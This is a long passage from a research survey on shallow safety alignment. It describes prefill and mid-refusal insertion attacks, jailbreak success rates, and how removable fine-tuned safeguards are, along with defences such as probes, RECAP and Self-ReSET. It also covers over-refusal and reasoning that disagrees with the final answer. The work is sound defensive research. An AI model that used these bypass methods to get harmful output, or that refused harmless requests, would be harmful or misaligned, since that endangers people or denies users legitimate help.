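The version called rethinking uses no training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the answer in progress, adds the role marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and the model continues the original answer.

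This works because the marker ends the sentence in progress, so the model can open a new turn instead of having to break off fluent instructions. Ordinary safety training has already prepared it for opening a turn. The method lets the model's shallow alignment operate again at each marker rather than deepening it.

In the other version, the software inserts the marker, runs a trained probe on the activations there and stops the answer if the probe flags it, so the model doesn't have to write any extra text. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because it reuses the model's earlier computations. A separate guard model has to process the whole text again, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens.

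### Results by depth and model

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with 500 harmful tokens supplied. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of harmful answers that the model or the added check stopped, and the last gives false alarms on XSTest's harmless questions.

| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | XSTest false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery examples | 58.1 | 47.0 | 12.8 |
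| Rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 8.6 |

The probe's 0.4% in the XSTest column includes only its own false alarms. The unmodified model already refuses 14.0% of the harmless questions, and the probe cannot undo those refusals because it can only stop answers. On seven ordinary benchmarks, from school mathematics to graduate-level science, the probe raised false alarms in at most 1.8% of cases. The recovery-trained Gemma refused slightly fewer XSTest questions than the original, although the paper reports more over-refusal for the Llama 2 version.

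Across all the open models tested, the probe stayed near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Rethinking depended on how well the developer had aligned the model. It exceeded 95% on most well-aligned models but did much worse on a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, where the probe still worked. Claude Sonnet 4 was available only through an interface that hides activations, so the researchers imitated the marker by adding another assistant message containing only the word "assistant". This raised refusal rates deep into a response from between 0% and 15% to at least 90%.

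In another test, the attacker changed only the request, and the attacked model wrote the harmful answer itself. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, averaged over GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP on 50 AdvBench requests. TAP is a relative of PAIR that searches a tree of rewordings.

| Model | Unmodified | Recovery examples | Rethinking | Linear probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
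| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 62.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | – | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0 | – | 31.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 | – | 60.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

These results make it unlikely that the probe recognises only GPT's style. They are a little weaker than the abstract's "below 3%", which Qwen exceeds, and Granite Guardian beat the probe on four of the five models. The probe's clear advantage is that it takes less compute. An attack counted as a failure if any check raised an alarm at any point, so an answer stopped after 400 tokens scored the same as one stopped after 25. None of the four attacks targets the probe, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked their own reset token.

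Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps. But 500 steps of the same training raised AutoDAN's success rate against the probe on Gemma from 2% to 50%.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model can thus continue a harmful answer even when it has a clear internal signal that the answer is harmful. Some failures that look like missing safety knowledge happen because the model doesn't use information it already encodes.

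A probe alone does not prove this, because it shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. A model trained on a lot of text would probably distinguish bomb-making instructions from recipes even without safety training. Refusal-like internal states are also a poor guide to which models resist attack. The rethinking results are stronger evidence because the model itself writes the refusal, with unchanged weights. The DeepSeek model fits poorly with the paper's claim that the method unlocks "innate" alignment, because the probe found the signal there but a fresh turn often didn't produce a refusal.

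Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether the harm signal influences what the model writes. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model. The prefill "Sure, here is" cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The network assesses the request before it reaches the prefill, so the prefill could not have changed that assessment, and a probe scored the requests as harmful with near certainty. When Kwon strengthened the harm signal during the answer, refusals returned in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for a change of the same size in an unrelated direction. Within a short window, strengthening the signal over the first half restored 42% of refusals, while strengthening it over the second half restored only 6%.

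So the signal influences refusal, but too weakly to overcome the opening. Kwon attributes the opening's effect to ordinary text prediction. Even in a base model with no safety training, blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. This result agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account of autoregressive consistency. Kwon worked alone and tested mostly small models, though the basic finding also held in a model with 14 billion parameters.

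If the missing part is the link between recognising and refusing, training could try to supply it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, reward the model when both signals are strong on harmful text. With a and b as the strengths of the harm and refusal signals and m as a target, the loss is

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

They apply it once at the request and once to the average of the first 32 answer tokens, and they penalise both signals on harmless text. The formula rewards each signal separately, so any link between them has to form indirectly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%.

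Code Attack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The attack disguises the request so well that the harm signal stays faint even while the model writes the answer, so the training has little to build on. Some attacks therefore do prevent the model from recognizing harm. Chua and colleagues did not test prefills, so it is unknown whether the link would hold a hundred tokens into a harmful answer.

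### A safeguard outside the weights

With Any-Depth Alignment, the model recovers only with the help of the software around it, and the model alone still fails after 25 harmful tokens. Under the behavioural definition of deep alignment, it seems reasonable to call the combined system deeply aligned and the model shallowly aligned, provided that reports of test results state which of the two the evaluators tested. The difference hardly matters to users of a hosted chatbot, because the company can run the checks on its own servers, where users cannot reach them.

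*Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that whoever runs a model with public weights can remove the checks, just as they could switch off a guard model. Removing them takes no skill or data, because the safeguard was never in the downloaded weights. The method therefore offers no protection against the people who run an open model, who also have the most freedom to prefill its answers.

Putting the safeguard into the weights makes it only slightly harder to remove. A single setting can ban the reset token, while fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless data removed recovery training in the ByteDance tests. About 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the training used by Chua and colleagues.

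## Teaching reasoning models to overrule unsafe thoughts

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and either can start badly. The answer can open harmfully, as in the Llama 2 experiments, or the reasoning can begin by working out how to fulfill a harmful request, and the answer then follows from it. An attacker who can prefill a model's answer can often prefill its reasoning too.

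A reasoning model can also recover before it answers, even after a hundred words of unsafe thinking. If users see only the answer, a late change of course does little harm. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) trains models to recover in this way. Peng, Smith and colleagues at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM introduced it in October 2025 in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* and revised the paper in August 2026.

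### How far models follow their opening thoughts

Peng and colleagues first tested how models continue reasoning that another model began. They mostly used DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The least safe of these had 1.5 billion parameters and the safest had 32 billion. For each of 313 harmful requests, the researchers took the first 200 words of reasoning from each of these two models and had other models continue from there. The table gives the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

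| Model | No supplied reasoning | 200 words from the least safe model | 200 words from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | about 95 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Being larger did not protect the 32B model, which lost half its score and ended up less safe than the 8B model. The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 36.4% with unsafe reasoning and rose by an average of 91.7% with safer reasoning, both in relative terms. Most of the rise comes from the smallest model, which had the most room to improve. Qwen3 4B, which comes from a different line of models, got worse even with the safest distilled model's reasoning, because that model was less safe than Qwen3.

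So the models tended to take on the quality of the reasoning they were given. The same happened in mathematics, where the 32B model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it had to continue the weakest model's work. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) similarly measures recovery outside safety as the gap between a model's performance with and without an unhelpful thought at the start of its reasoning.

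Changing only the first word of a model's reasoning can make it safer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that distilled models nearly always start their reasoning with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. Forcing an 8B model to start with "Safety" instead cut its rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5%, and a 7B model's rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1%. Longer reminders were not reliably better. With an eight-token sentence about thinking of safety first, the 8B model still gave harmful answers to 10.5% of requests, and its refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 5.2% to 22.4%, so some of the improvement came from a general reluctance to answer.

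Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token and left the rest of the model unchanged. At the start of the reasoning, this token cut the 8B model's rate of harmful answers to 2.2%. With a token trained for the start of the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%, slightly worse than with no token. Multimodal models, which also take images, seem similarly sensitive to early interventions in their reasoning. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), a short reminder within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to make the rest safe.

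### Reinforcement learning from a bad start

RECAP gives the model bad openings to its reasoning during reinforcement learning. The main experiments used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For about half of the harmful and harmless requests, the model's reasoning started with up to 500 words written by another model.

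For harmful requests, the supplied reasoning was a case for helping. A distilled Qwen 7B model wrote five versions, and the researchers kept one that the classifier Llama Guard rated unsafe, or the least safe-looking one if none qualified. For harmless requests, the supplied reasoning was a case for refusing, written by a copy of the same Qwen model that the researchers had made overcautious. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, for example, the reasoning might be that the question is unsafe and should not be answered. The model being trained has to overrule the supplied reasoning in both cases, refusing the harmful request and helping with the harmless one, so it earns a poor reward if it refuses everything.

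The model writes 16 continuations for each prompt, each with the rest of the reasoning and a final answer. The reward depends only on the final answer. IBM's Granite Guardian scores the safety of answers to harmful requests, a Llama model checks whether answers to harmless ones actually help, and mathematics answers earn a reward if they are correct. The training algorithm, DAPO, compares each reward with the others in its group:

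Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

It then maximises

E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) · Aᵢ ) ]

where ρᵢₜ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping this ratio keeps each update small. The inner sum starts after the last supplied token, and N counts only the tokens that the model wrote. The borrowed reasoning is therefore context, like the harmful text in a supervised recovery example, and training never makes the model more likely to write it.

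Suppose the model recovers and gives a safe answer in two of 16 continuations of an unsafe start, and that a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each token in the two recoveries has an advantage A of +2.65, and each token in the other 14 continuations has an A of −0.38, so training makes the recoveries more likely.

The same model might refuse all 16 times from a normal start. Every answer would then earn a good reward, and DAPO discards such groups because they offer nothing to compare. If the model's own reasoning turned unsafe in 1% of answers, only about 15% of groups would contain such an answer, and it would show only one way of continuing from that point. RECAP starts all 16 continuations from unsafe reasoning, so training can compare answers that turn back with answers that carry on.

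The model must already be able to recover sometimes. If none of the 16 continuations recovers, all the rewards are zero and DAPO discards that group too. The distilled Llama model gave safe answers after unsafe reasoning in 45% of cases, so it had enough successes to learn from.

RECAP leaves open when the model rejects the unsafe reasoning and what words it uses, while supervised recovery examples fix both. The model can continue the unsafe reasoning for a while before it objects. Young's zero-gradient argument applies only weakly here because the reward isn't determined until the final answer, after all the reasoning.

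### Results on jailbreaks, harmless questions and mathematics

The comparison models had ordinary DAPO training on the same prompts, without supplied reasoning. The table gives the percentage of safe, helpful or correct answers, depending on the test, so higher is always better.

| Test | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, ordinary RL | Llama 8B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, ordinary RL | Qwen 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
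| Direct harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| The same, from an unsafe start | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| Jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Expert-written jailbreaks (Fortress) | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| Harmless questions (XSTest) | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 88.80 | 90.00 |

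The two methods perform almost equally well on plain harmful requests. The gap is wide when the reasoning starts with an unsafe opening, as expected, because only the RECAP models were trained on such openings. The test openings came from a 1.5B model that had not supplied the training openings, so the RECAP models had learned something more general than how to respond to one model's style. In another experiment, a Qwen3 4B model did almost as well when its training openings came from a Llama model.

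The jailbreak results are the most important because those tests supplied no reasoning, so the models had to avoid unsafe thoughts or recover from ones they produced themselves. Ordinary RL was ahead on WildJailbreak early in training, but RECAP later overtook it.

The 8B model also improved against attacks absent from its training. Its share of safe answers against the suffix attack GCG was 88.1% with RECAP, compared with 71.0% with ordinary RL. Against one form of Code Attack, it was 84.8% with RECAP and 63.1% with ordinary RL. Recovery examples had left Llama 2 quite vulnerable to Code Attack. A reasoning model may have an advantage against such disguised requests because it can work out what they mean before it answers. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a request hides the name of a gun accessory in circled letters. Both models decode it, but the one with ordinary training continues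 to look for designs, while the RECAP model reasons that supplying them might be illegal and changes course.

GPT-4o judged most of these answers. On a sample of 250 from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, human raters judged 82.0% safe with ordinary RL and 92.8% with RECAP, almost the same as GPT-4o's figures.

The effect on over-refusal is less predictable. RECAP improved the 8B model's XSTest score by 14 points over ordinary RL, and a Qwen3 4B model's by 19. With a simpler reward that only marked answers safe or unsafe, the 8B model gained six points and the 14B model gained nothing. It is also unclear how much the refusing starts contributed. The experiments that varied the supplied reasoning added it only to harmful requests, so no experiment directly compares training with and without refusing starts.

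The paper includes a theorem that RECAP should earn a higher expected reward than ordinary DAPO, though its assumptions already contain most of that conclusion. The guaranteed advantage is roughly the gain from practising on bad starts, minus training errors and any gain on bad starts from ordinary training. Peng and colleagues expect that last gain to be close to zero, but ordinary training raised the 8B model's score from an unsafe start by 34 points, so training on final answers alone can evidently teach a reasoning model a good deal about recovery.

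### Which openings help, and how many

Extra reasoning in the prompt does not help by itself. In one experiment on the 8B model, the researchers supplied unsafe reasoning, no reasoning or safe reasoning for the same harmful requests. These were the percentages of safe or helpful answers:

| Supplied reasoning in training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.05 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
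| None | 97.44 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Training with safe openings worked much worse than training with none. A model given safe reasoning can earn its reward by continuing it, so it doesn't learn to start safely by itself or to turn back from unsafe reasoning. In many groups, all the responses would also have been good, and DAPO would have discarded those groups. At test time, without the supplied reasoning, the model was not much safer than before training.

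This also counts against the simpler explanation that RECAP works because models see more text about safety. The safe openings were all about safety, but the unsafe openings worked better because continuing them earned a low reward.

The next table varies the share of harmful requests that came with unsafe reasoning.

| Share with an unsafe start | StrongREJECT from an unsafe start | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
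|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |

A quarter was enough for most of the improvement from an unsafe start, but not for any improvement on jailbreaks. Three quarters gave the best jailbreak score. When every harmful request had an unsafe start, the model did about as well on jailbreaks as with half, but it refused more harmless questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model that never begins its own reasoning on harmful requests doesn't learn how to begin it safely. They settled on half as a compromise. Qi and colleagues likewise kept plain refusals in half of their safety examples. (These scores appear to come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

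Longer openings helped up to a point. Lengthening them from 100 to 500 words raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.9% to 83.7%. At 700 words it fell to 80.6%, although the Fortress score still rose. The clearest harm was to helpfulness, with the XSTest score falling from 91.2% to 86.8%. The researchers think the model comes to rely too much on the supplied text.

### Attackers who control the reasoning

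Someone who knows about the training could try to stop the model from recovering. Peng and colleagues tested two such attacks. The first supplied all of the reasoning and closed it, so the model had to answer immediately. The 8B model still gave safe answers in 98.1% of cases with RECAP, compared with 70.3% after ordinary RL. The second let the model respond, then repeatedly pushed it back to the same bad start. After three rounds, the scores were 97.4% with RECAP and 69.7% after ordinary RL.

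These two attacks are harder to resist than a single prefill, but neither searches for the reasoning most likely to make a RECAP model comply. The attack on the reset token did optimise its text against the defence.

### Borrowed reasoning and the model's own

RECAP's openings come from other models, a limitation it shares with supervised recovery examples. Self-ReSET avoids this by training a model on unsafe reasoning it has just produced. During training, a guard model labels the reasoning token by token. When two consecutive tokens are labeled unsafe or controversial, the software cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe point and stores the opening. Later rounds start from these openings and again reward only the final answer. The store keeps the 256 most recent openings, so its contents change as the model's mistakes change. This is close to how DAgger collects the situations a learner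 gets itself into.

The Self-ReSET team, Zhang and colleagues, also reimplemented RECAP, since its code was not yet public. On the distilled Llama 8B model, RECAP gave 93.0% safe answers on WildJailbreak, compared with 87.8% for ordinary RL, a smaller gain than the Meta team had found. On Qwen3 8B, RECAP scored 80.2%, below ordinary RL's 82.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the Meta team's ten-point gain on the smaller Qwen3 4B. The two teams used different prompts and rewards, and nobody has worked out which difference mattered.

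They then had models continue from unsafe reasoning collected on WildJailbreak. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after the shortest opening of that reasoning (50 tokens) and after all of it.

| Training | Llama 8B, 50 tokens | Llama 8B, full | Qwen3 8B, 50 tokens | Qwen3 8B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary RL | 52.8 | 22.0 | 56.6 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 72.4 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
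| Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

The RECAP figures are far below the 98.70% that the Meta team reported from an unsafe start. The tests differ in difficulty, since these requests were jailbreaks that had already led the reasoning astray, and this test closely resembles Self-ReSET's own training. Even so, a model that recovers from another model's thoughts on a plainly harmful request may not recover from more natural mistakes. RECAP's scores also fall as the unsafe reasoning gets longer. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness with harmful openings longer than those in training.

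Both methods performed poorly on reasoning that turns harmful gradually while looking harmless. On one such test, the Llama 8B model gave safe answers in 1% of cases after ordinary RL, 10.5% after RECAP and 37% after Self-ReSET.

### Whether the visible reasoning drives the answer

RECAP models can answer safely without first correcting their visible reasoning. In one test, the attack supplied all of the reasoning, which pointed towards helping, and the model still answered safely 98% of the time. In those cases, it must have rejected the request when it began the answer. That is good for safety, but it means that a safe answer is weak evidence that the model corrected its reasoning.

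*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* measures how often a model's reasoning and answer disagree about safety. It counts reasoning as safe if a guard model finds no harm in it, or if the model recognises the harm and acts on it in at least one sentence. When Google's Gemma 4 8B was given unsafe openings, the share of safe reasoning traces on StrongREJECT fell from 89.1% to 52.1%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. Disagreement increased in nine of ten comparisons across five models and two sets of requests. The paper calls this mismatch "deceptive", though it can occur without any intention to mislead. It is still a problem if users can read the reasoning, which may contain the harmful information.

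The paper attributes the problem to rewards based only on answers, including RECAP's, and adds a reward for reasoning that recognises harm. *SAVeR²* (2026) similarly finds that ordinary reinforcement learning makes final answers safe but not the reasoning behind them, and trains models to write explicit safety assessments. But a reward for safe-looking thoughts could also teach a model to write them even when they don't affect its answer.

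*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives reason to worry that reasoning may do little to change a model's decision to refuse or comply. In four open models, including Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe on the network's activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one case of refusal and one of compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The text of that first token predicted almost nothing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different decisions.

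This is consistent with the sensitivity to opening thoughts, because a decision can be predictable when the model reasons undisturbed and still change when someone forces a different first word. It also casts doubt on whether later signs of reflection affect the answer. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut the reasoning off before and after each switch and sampled 100 answers from both places. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

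Peng and colleagues count such reflections as evidence for their method. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the RECAP model's responses contained one, compared with 43.9% after ordinary RL. When the model continued from unsafe supplied text, more than two thirds of the first reflections came after the first quarter of the new reasoning, so it was not simply reacting to the end of the supplied text. These figures don't measure whether the reflections change the outcome. Ri and colleagues tested nine other defences, most of which made models safer only by making them refuse harmless requests more often. They did not test RECAP, but running their before-and-after test on a RECAP model would show whether its reflections change the outcome.

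The RECAP models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the distilled ones started with weak safety training. Larger models with thorough safety training may have less to gain, and there are hints of this in the reproduction on Qwen3 8B. The tests also used single requests, with answers of at most about 8,000 tokens. An agent working for hours with tools could take a harmful action before it reconsiders, and a safe final answer would not undo that action.

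## Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

The prefills described so far put harmful text at the very start of a model's answer or reasoning. Two papers from June 2026 put it later, after the model has begun to refuse. Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal off at a random point and attach the opening of a harmful answer. Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, let the model write its own answer but insert a short phrase partway through. In both experiments the models often went on to help. Both papers conclude that teaching models to recover from harmful starts of any length is too narrow a goal for safety training.

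### Where the harmful text sits, and how much of it there is

An ordinary prefill test changes two things together. A model that receives forty harmful tokens has forty tokens of harmful text in front of it and is also forty tokens into its answer. Inserting the text into a refusal separates the two. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, the model has to continue from

x, r₁, …, rᵢ, h₁, …, hₘ

where x is the request, r a refusal and h a harmful answer. The position i is random, and m is the number of harmful tokens. With i = 0 this is a normal prefill.

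Lyu and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B-Chat after some further training on plain refusals. With 50 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time, whether the tokens were placed in the middle of a refusal or at the start of the answer. With 25 tokens, the rates were 76.6% in the middle and 75.3% at the start, and with 100 they were 85.8% and 84.3%. A refusal already under way therefore gave the model no measurable protection. They attribute this to autoregressive consistency, meaning that the model continues in the most recent direction of the text.

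These rates are probably too high. An attack counted as a success if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so a model that drifted into harmless advice would have counted as unsafe. Qi and colleagues, who used a judge to assess the answers, had found a rate of 57.0% for the original Llama model after 40 harmful tokens. The keyword check can also miss a successful attack, when a model apologises and then continues with the harmful answer.

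Park and Kim used a much shorter insertion, a single phrase announcing harmful help, and had two classifiers judge the answers. Position mattered much more in their test. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 67% of requests when the phrase came at the very start, 29% when it came after five tokens, 2% after ten and none after twenty. Mistral 7B's vulnerability decreased more slowly and remained at the latest positions tested. Qwen 2.5 7B stayed vulnerable at every position tested. Park and Kim write that short insertions can change safety behaviour at any step, which fits their results for Mistral and Qwen but not for Llama.

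Inserting phrases with no harmful content, such as a remark about thinking the matter over, still led Llama to give harmful answers to about a quarter of the JailbreakBench requests, compared with none when nothing was inserted. In those cases, interrupting the refusal was apparently enough for the model to produce harmful content on its own.

### Training from the worst of 32 positions

Lyu and colleagues propose to search for bad states during training, an idea they call adversarial safety alignment. It borrows from adversarial training in image recognition, where a program looks for the small change to a picture that most confuses the classifier and then trains the classifier on the changed picture. Their version minimises

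E[ −log P(r | x, s*) ]

where s* is the partial answer, among a set of candidates, from which the current model most favours harm. To build the candidates, they take a refusal, choose 32 random positions in it, and at each one cut the refusal and attach the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. Each candidate s then gets a score:

Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next stretch of the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most likely of four short stock refusal openings.

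Suppose that at one position H is −0.7 and R is −2.5, so the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of about 0.50 each and the best refusal opening about 0.08 per token. Φ is then 1.8. At another position H is −0.9 and R is −1.4, so Φ is only 0.5. Training uses the first position, where Φ is higher, and teaches the model to write the whole refusal from there. As with recovery examples, the harmful text is only context, and half of each training batch consists of harmless requests with their usual answers.

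In image recognition, the search usually maximises the same loss that training then minimises. Here, the search compares harm with refusal, while training only raises the probability of the refusal. The search is also narrow, because it moves one fixed piece of harmful text around inside one refusal and never looks for more persuasive text. Lyu and colleagues present it as a practical approximation, since an exact search over all possible states is infeasible.

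### Three trainings compared

The experiment used three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each trained on the 256 requests published by Qi and colleagues. One copy learned plain refusals, one learned to refuse after a harmful start of 50 tokens, and one received the insertion training just described. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in percent.

| Training | Test | 25 harmful tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
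|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | Inserted | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Harmful starts | Inserted | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
| Insertions | Inserted | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Plain refusals | At the start | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Harmful starts | At the start | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Insertions | At the start | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |

Training on harmful starts carried over to insertions better than the paper's argument might suggest. At 50 tokens it prevented more than two thirds of the successful attacks, although the training data included no refusals that turned harmful. Insertion training prevented most of the rest. The insertion-trained model also recovered from harmful starts nearly as well as the model trained only on them. If the same held generally, insertion training would be the better choice, because it does much better on insertions and only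 slightly worse on harmful starts.

The comparison puts the older method at an unnecessary disadvantage. The original recipe cut harmful answers at anywhere from 1 to 100 tokens and mixed in plain refusals, while this version always used 50 tokens. With the original recipe, Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 4.5% at 40 tokens, though their judge was stricter. Starts of 75 or 100 tokens were longer than any in this version's training, so the 21% at 100 tokens may reflect the fixed length as much as the method. Because the length was fixed, the model also trained on the same 256 partial answers in every pass through the data, while the insertion-trained model kept getting new positions. That added variety could explain part of the insertion-trained model's advantage.

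It is also unclear how much the search contributed. Lyu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, a model trained on one random position per example with no scoring. If such a model did as well, varying the training data would be enough, and the adversarial part of the objective would be unnecessary.

Results for insertions were similar on two newer models. At 100 inserted tokens, insertion training brought the success rate to 10.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and 6.6% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 35.3% and 24.8% after training on harmful starts. When the response began with harmful text, insertion training did at least as well as the other method on Llama 3.1 at 50 tokens or more. On Gemma it did worse at every length, with 13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens and 29.2% against 22.6% at 100. Insertion training placed harmful text only inside refusals, so a model could learn to return to a refusal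 without learning equally well to begin one after harmful text.

Attacks through the prompt also succeeded less often. On 200 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 34.5% to 2.5% for the suffix attack GCG, and from 7.5% to 1.0% for PAIR, which rewords the request. These results compare insertion training only with the original chat model, so they don't show whether it protects against these attacks better than training on recovery examples or even on extra plain refusals.

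### Changing course in both directions

Park and Kim noticed that the effect also works the other way. A refusal phrase forced into a harmful answer often makes the model stop helping. They use both kinds of turn to build training data from the model's own writing:

1. Let the model answer a harmful request, and compare its internal activations at each token with those typical of refusing and of complying answers.
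2. When a refusing answer clearly resembles refusal, insert the harmful phrase and let the model continue. Keep the result if a classifier, Llama Guard 3, finds the continuation harmful.
3. When a complying answer clearly resembles compliance, insert a refusal phrase instead, and keep the result if the continuation is safe.
4. Pair the answer that turned safe, s, with the answer to the same request that turned unsafe, u.

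The model then trains on the pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no copy of the original model for comparison. The loss is

−log σ( (β/|s|) log P(s | x) − (β/|u|) log P(u | x) − γ )

where |s| and |u| are the lengths in tokens. Dividing by length turns each term into an average per token, so a long answer does not lose merely because it is long. With the values that Park and Kim used, β = 2.5 and γ = 0.75, the expression in brackets reaches zero when the average log-probability of s exceeds that of u by 0.3. The tokens of the safe answer are then typically about 35% more probable than those of the unsafe one. The loss keeps falling beyond that point, but more and more slowly.

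After training, the procedure repeats with the new model, adding the failures it finds to the old ones and training again. The first round produced 342 pairs for Llama, 298 for Mistral and 332 for Qwen, and the second added 29, 50 and 84. This is closer than the original recovery examples to DAgger, the imitation-learning method that keeps collecting the learner's latest mistakes. The inserted phrase is still fixed and supplied from outside, but the model writes the text before and after it. One round takes about two hours of generation and 30 to 40 minutes of training on a single consumer graphics card.

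The paper does not explain where the 342 safe halves of the pairs came from. The algorithm sorts each request by whether the model refused it or complied, which should yield only one half of a pair. Llama Guard classified none of Llama's plain answers to these requests as harmful, so there should have been no complying answers in which to insert a refusal. Perhaps the safe halves came from answers that an earlier insertion had already turned harmful.

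A more important difference from recovery examples is that the loss, as written, covers every token of both answers, including the part before the insertion. The safe answer begins by complying, so training raises the probability of that harmful opening along with the recovery. The unsafe answer begins with a refusal, so training lowers the probability of that refusal along with the harm that follows. In a recovery example, the harmful text is never a target. The two answers also open differently, so the effects on their openings don't cancel as they did in the reset-token training, where the answers shared an opening. The openings are short compared with the continuations, which limits the damage, but the results still show a faint sign of it. According to OpenAI's moderation service, Llama's rate of harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests rose from 0.2% to 2.9% over two rounds, although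 Llama Guard still flagged none.

### Results on Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Park and Kim compared their method with several others. Circuit breaker training disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave safely while an optimiser disturbs its activations. SafeProbing has the model assess its own answer at intervals. The test inserted the harmful phrase as soon as the model's activations resembled those of a refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured with OpenAI's moderation service before the slash and Llama Guard after it.

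| Model | Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 92.1 / 89.7 | 61.3 / 48.1 |
| | Circuit breakers | 39.8 / 38.3 | 29.7 / 26.6 |
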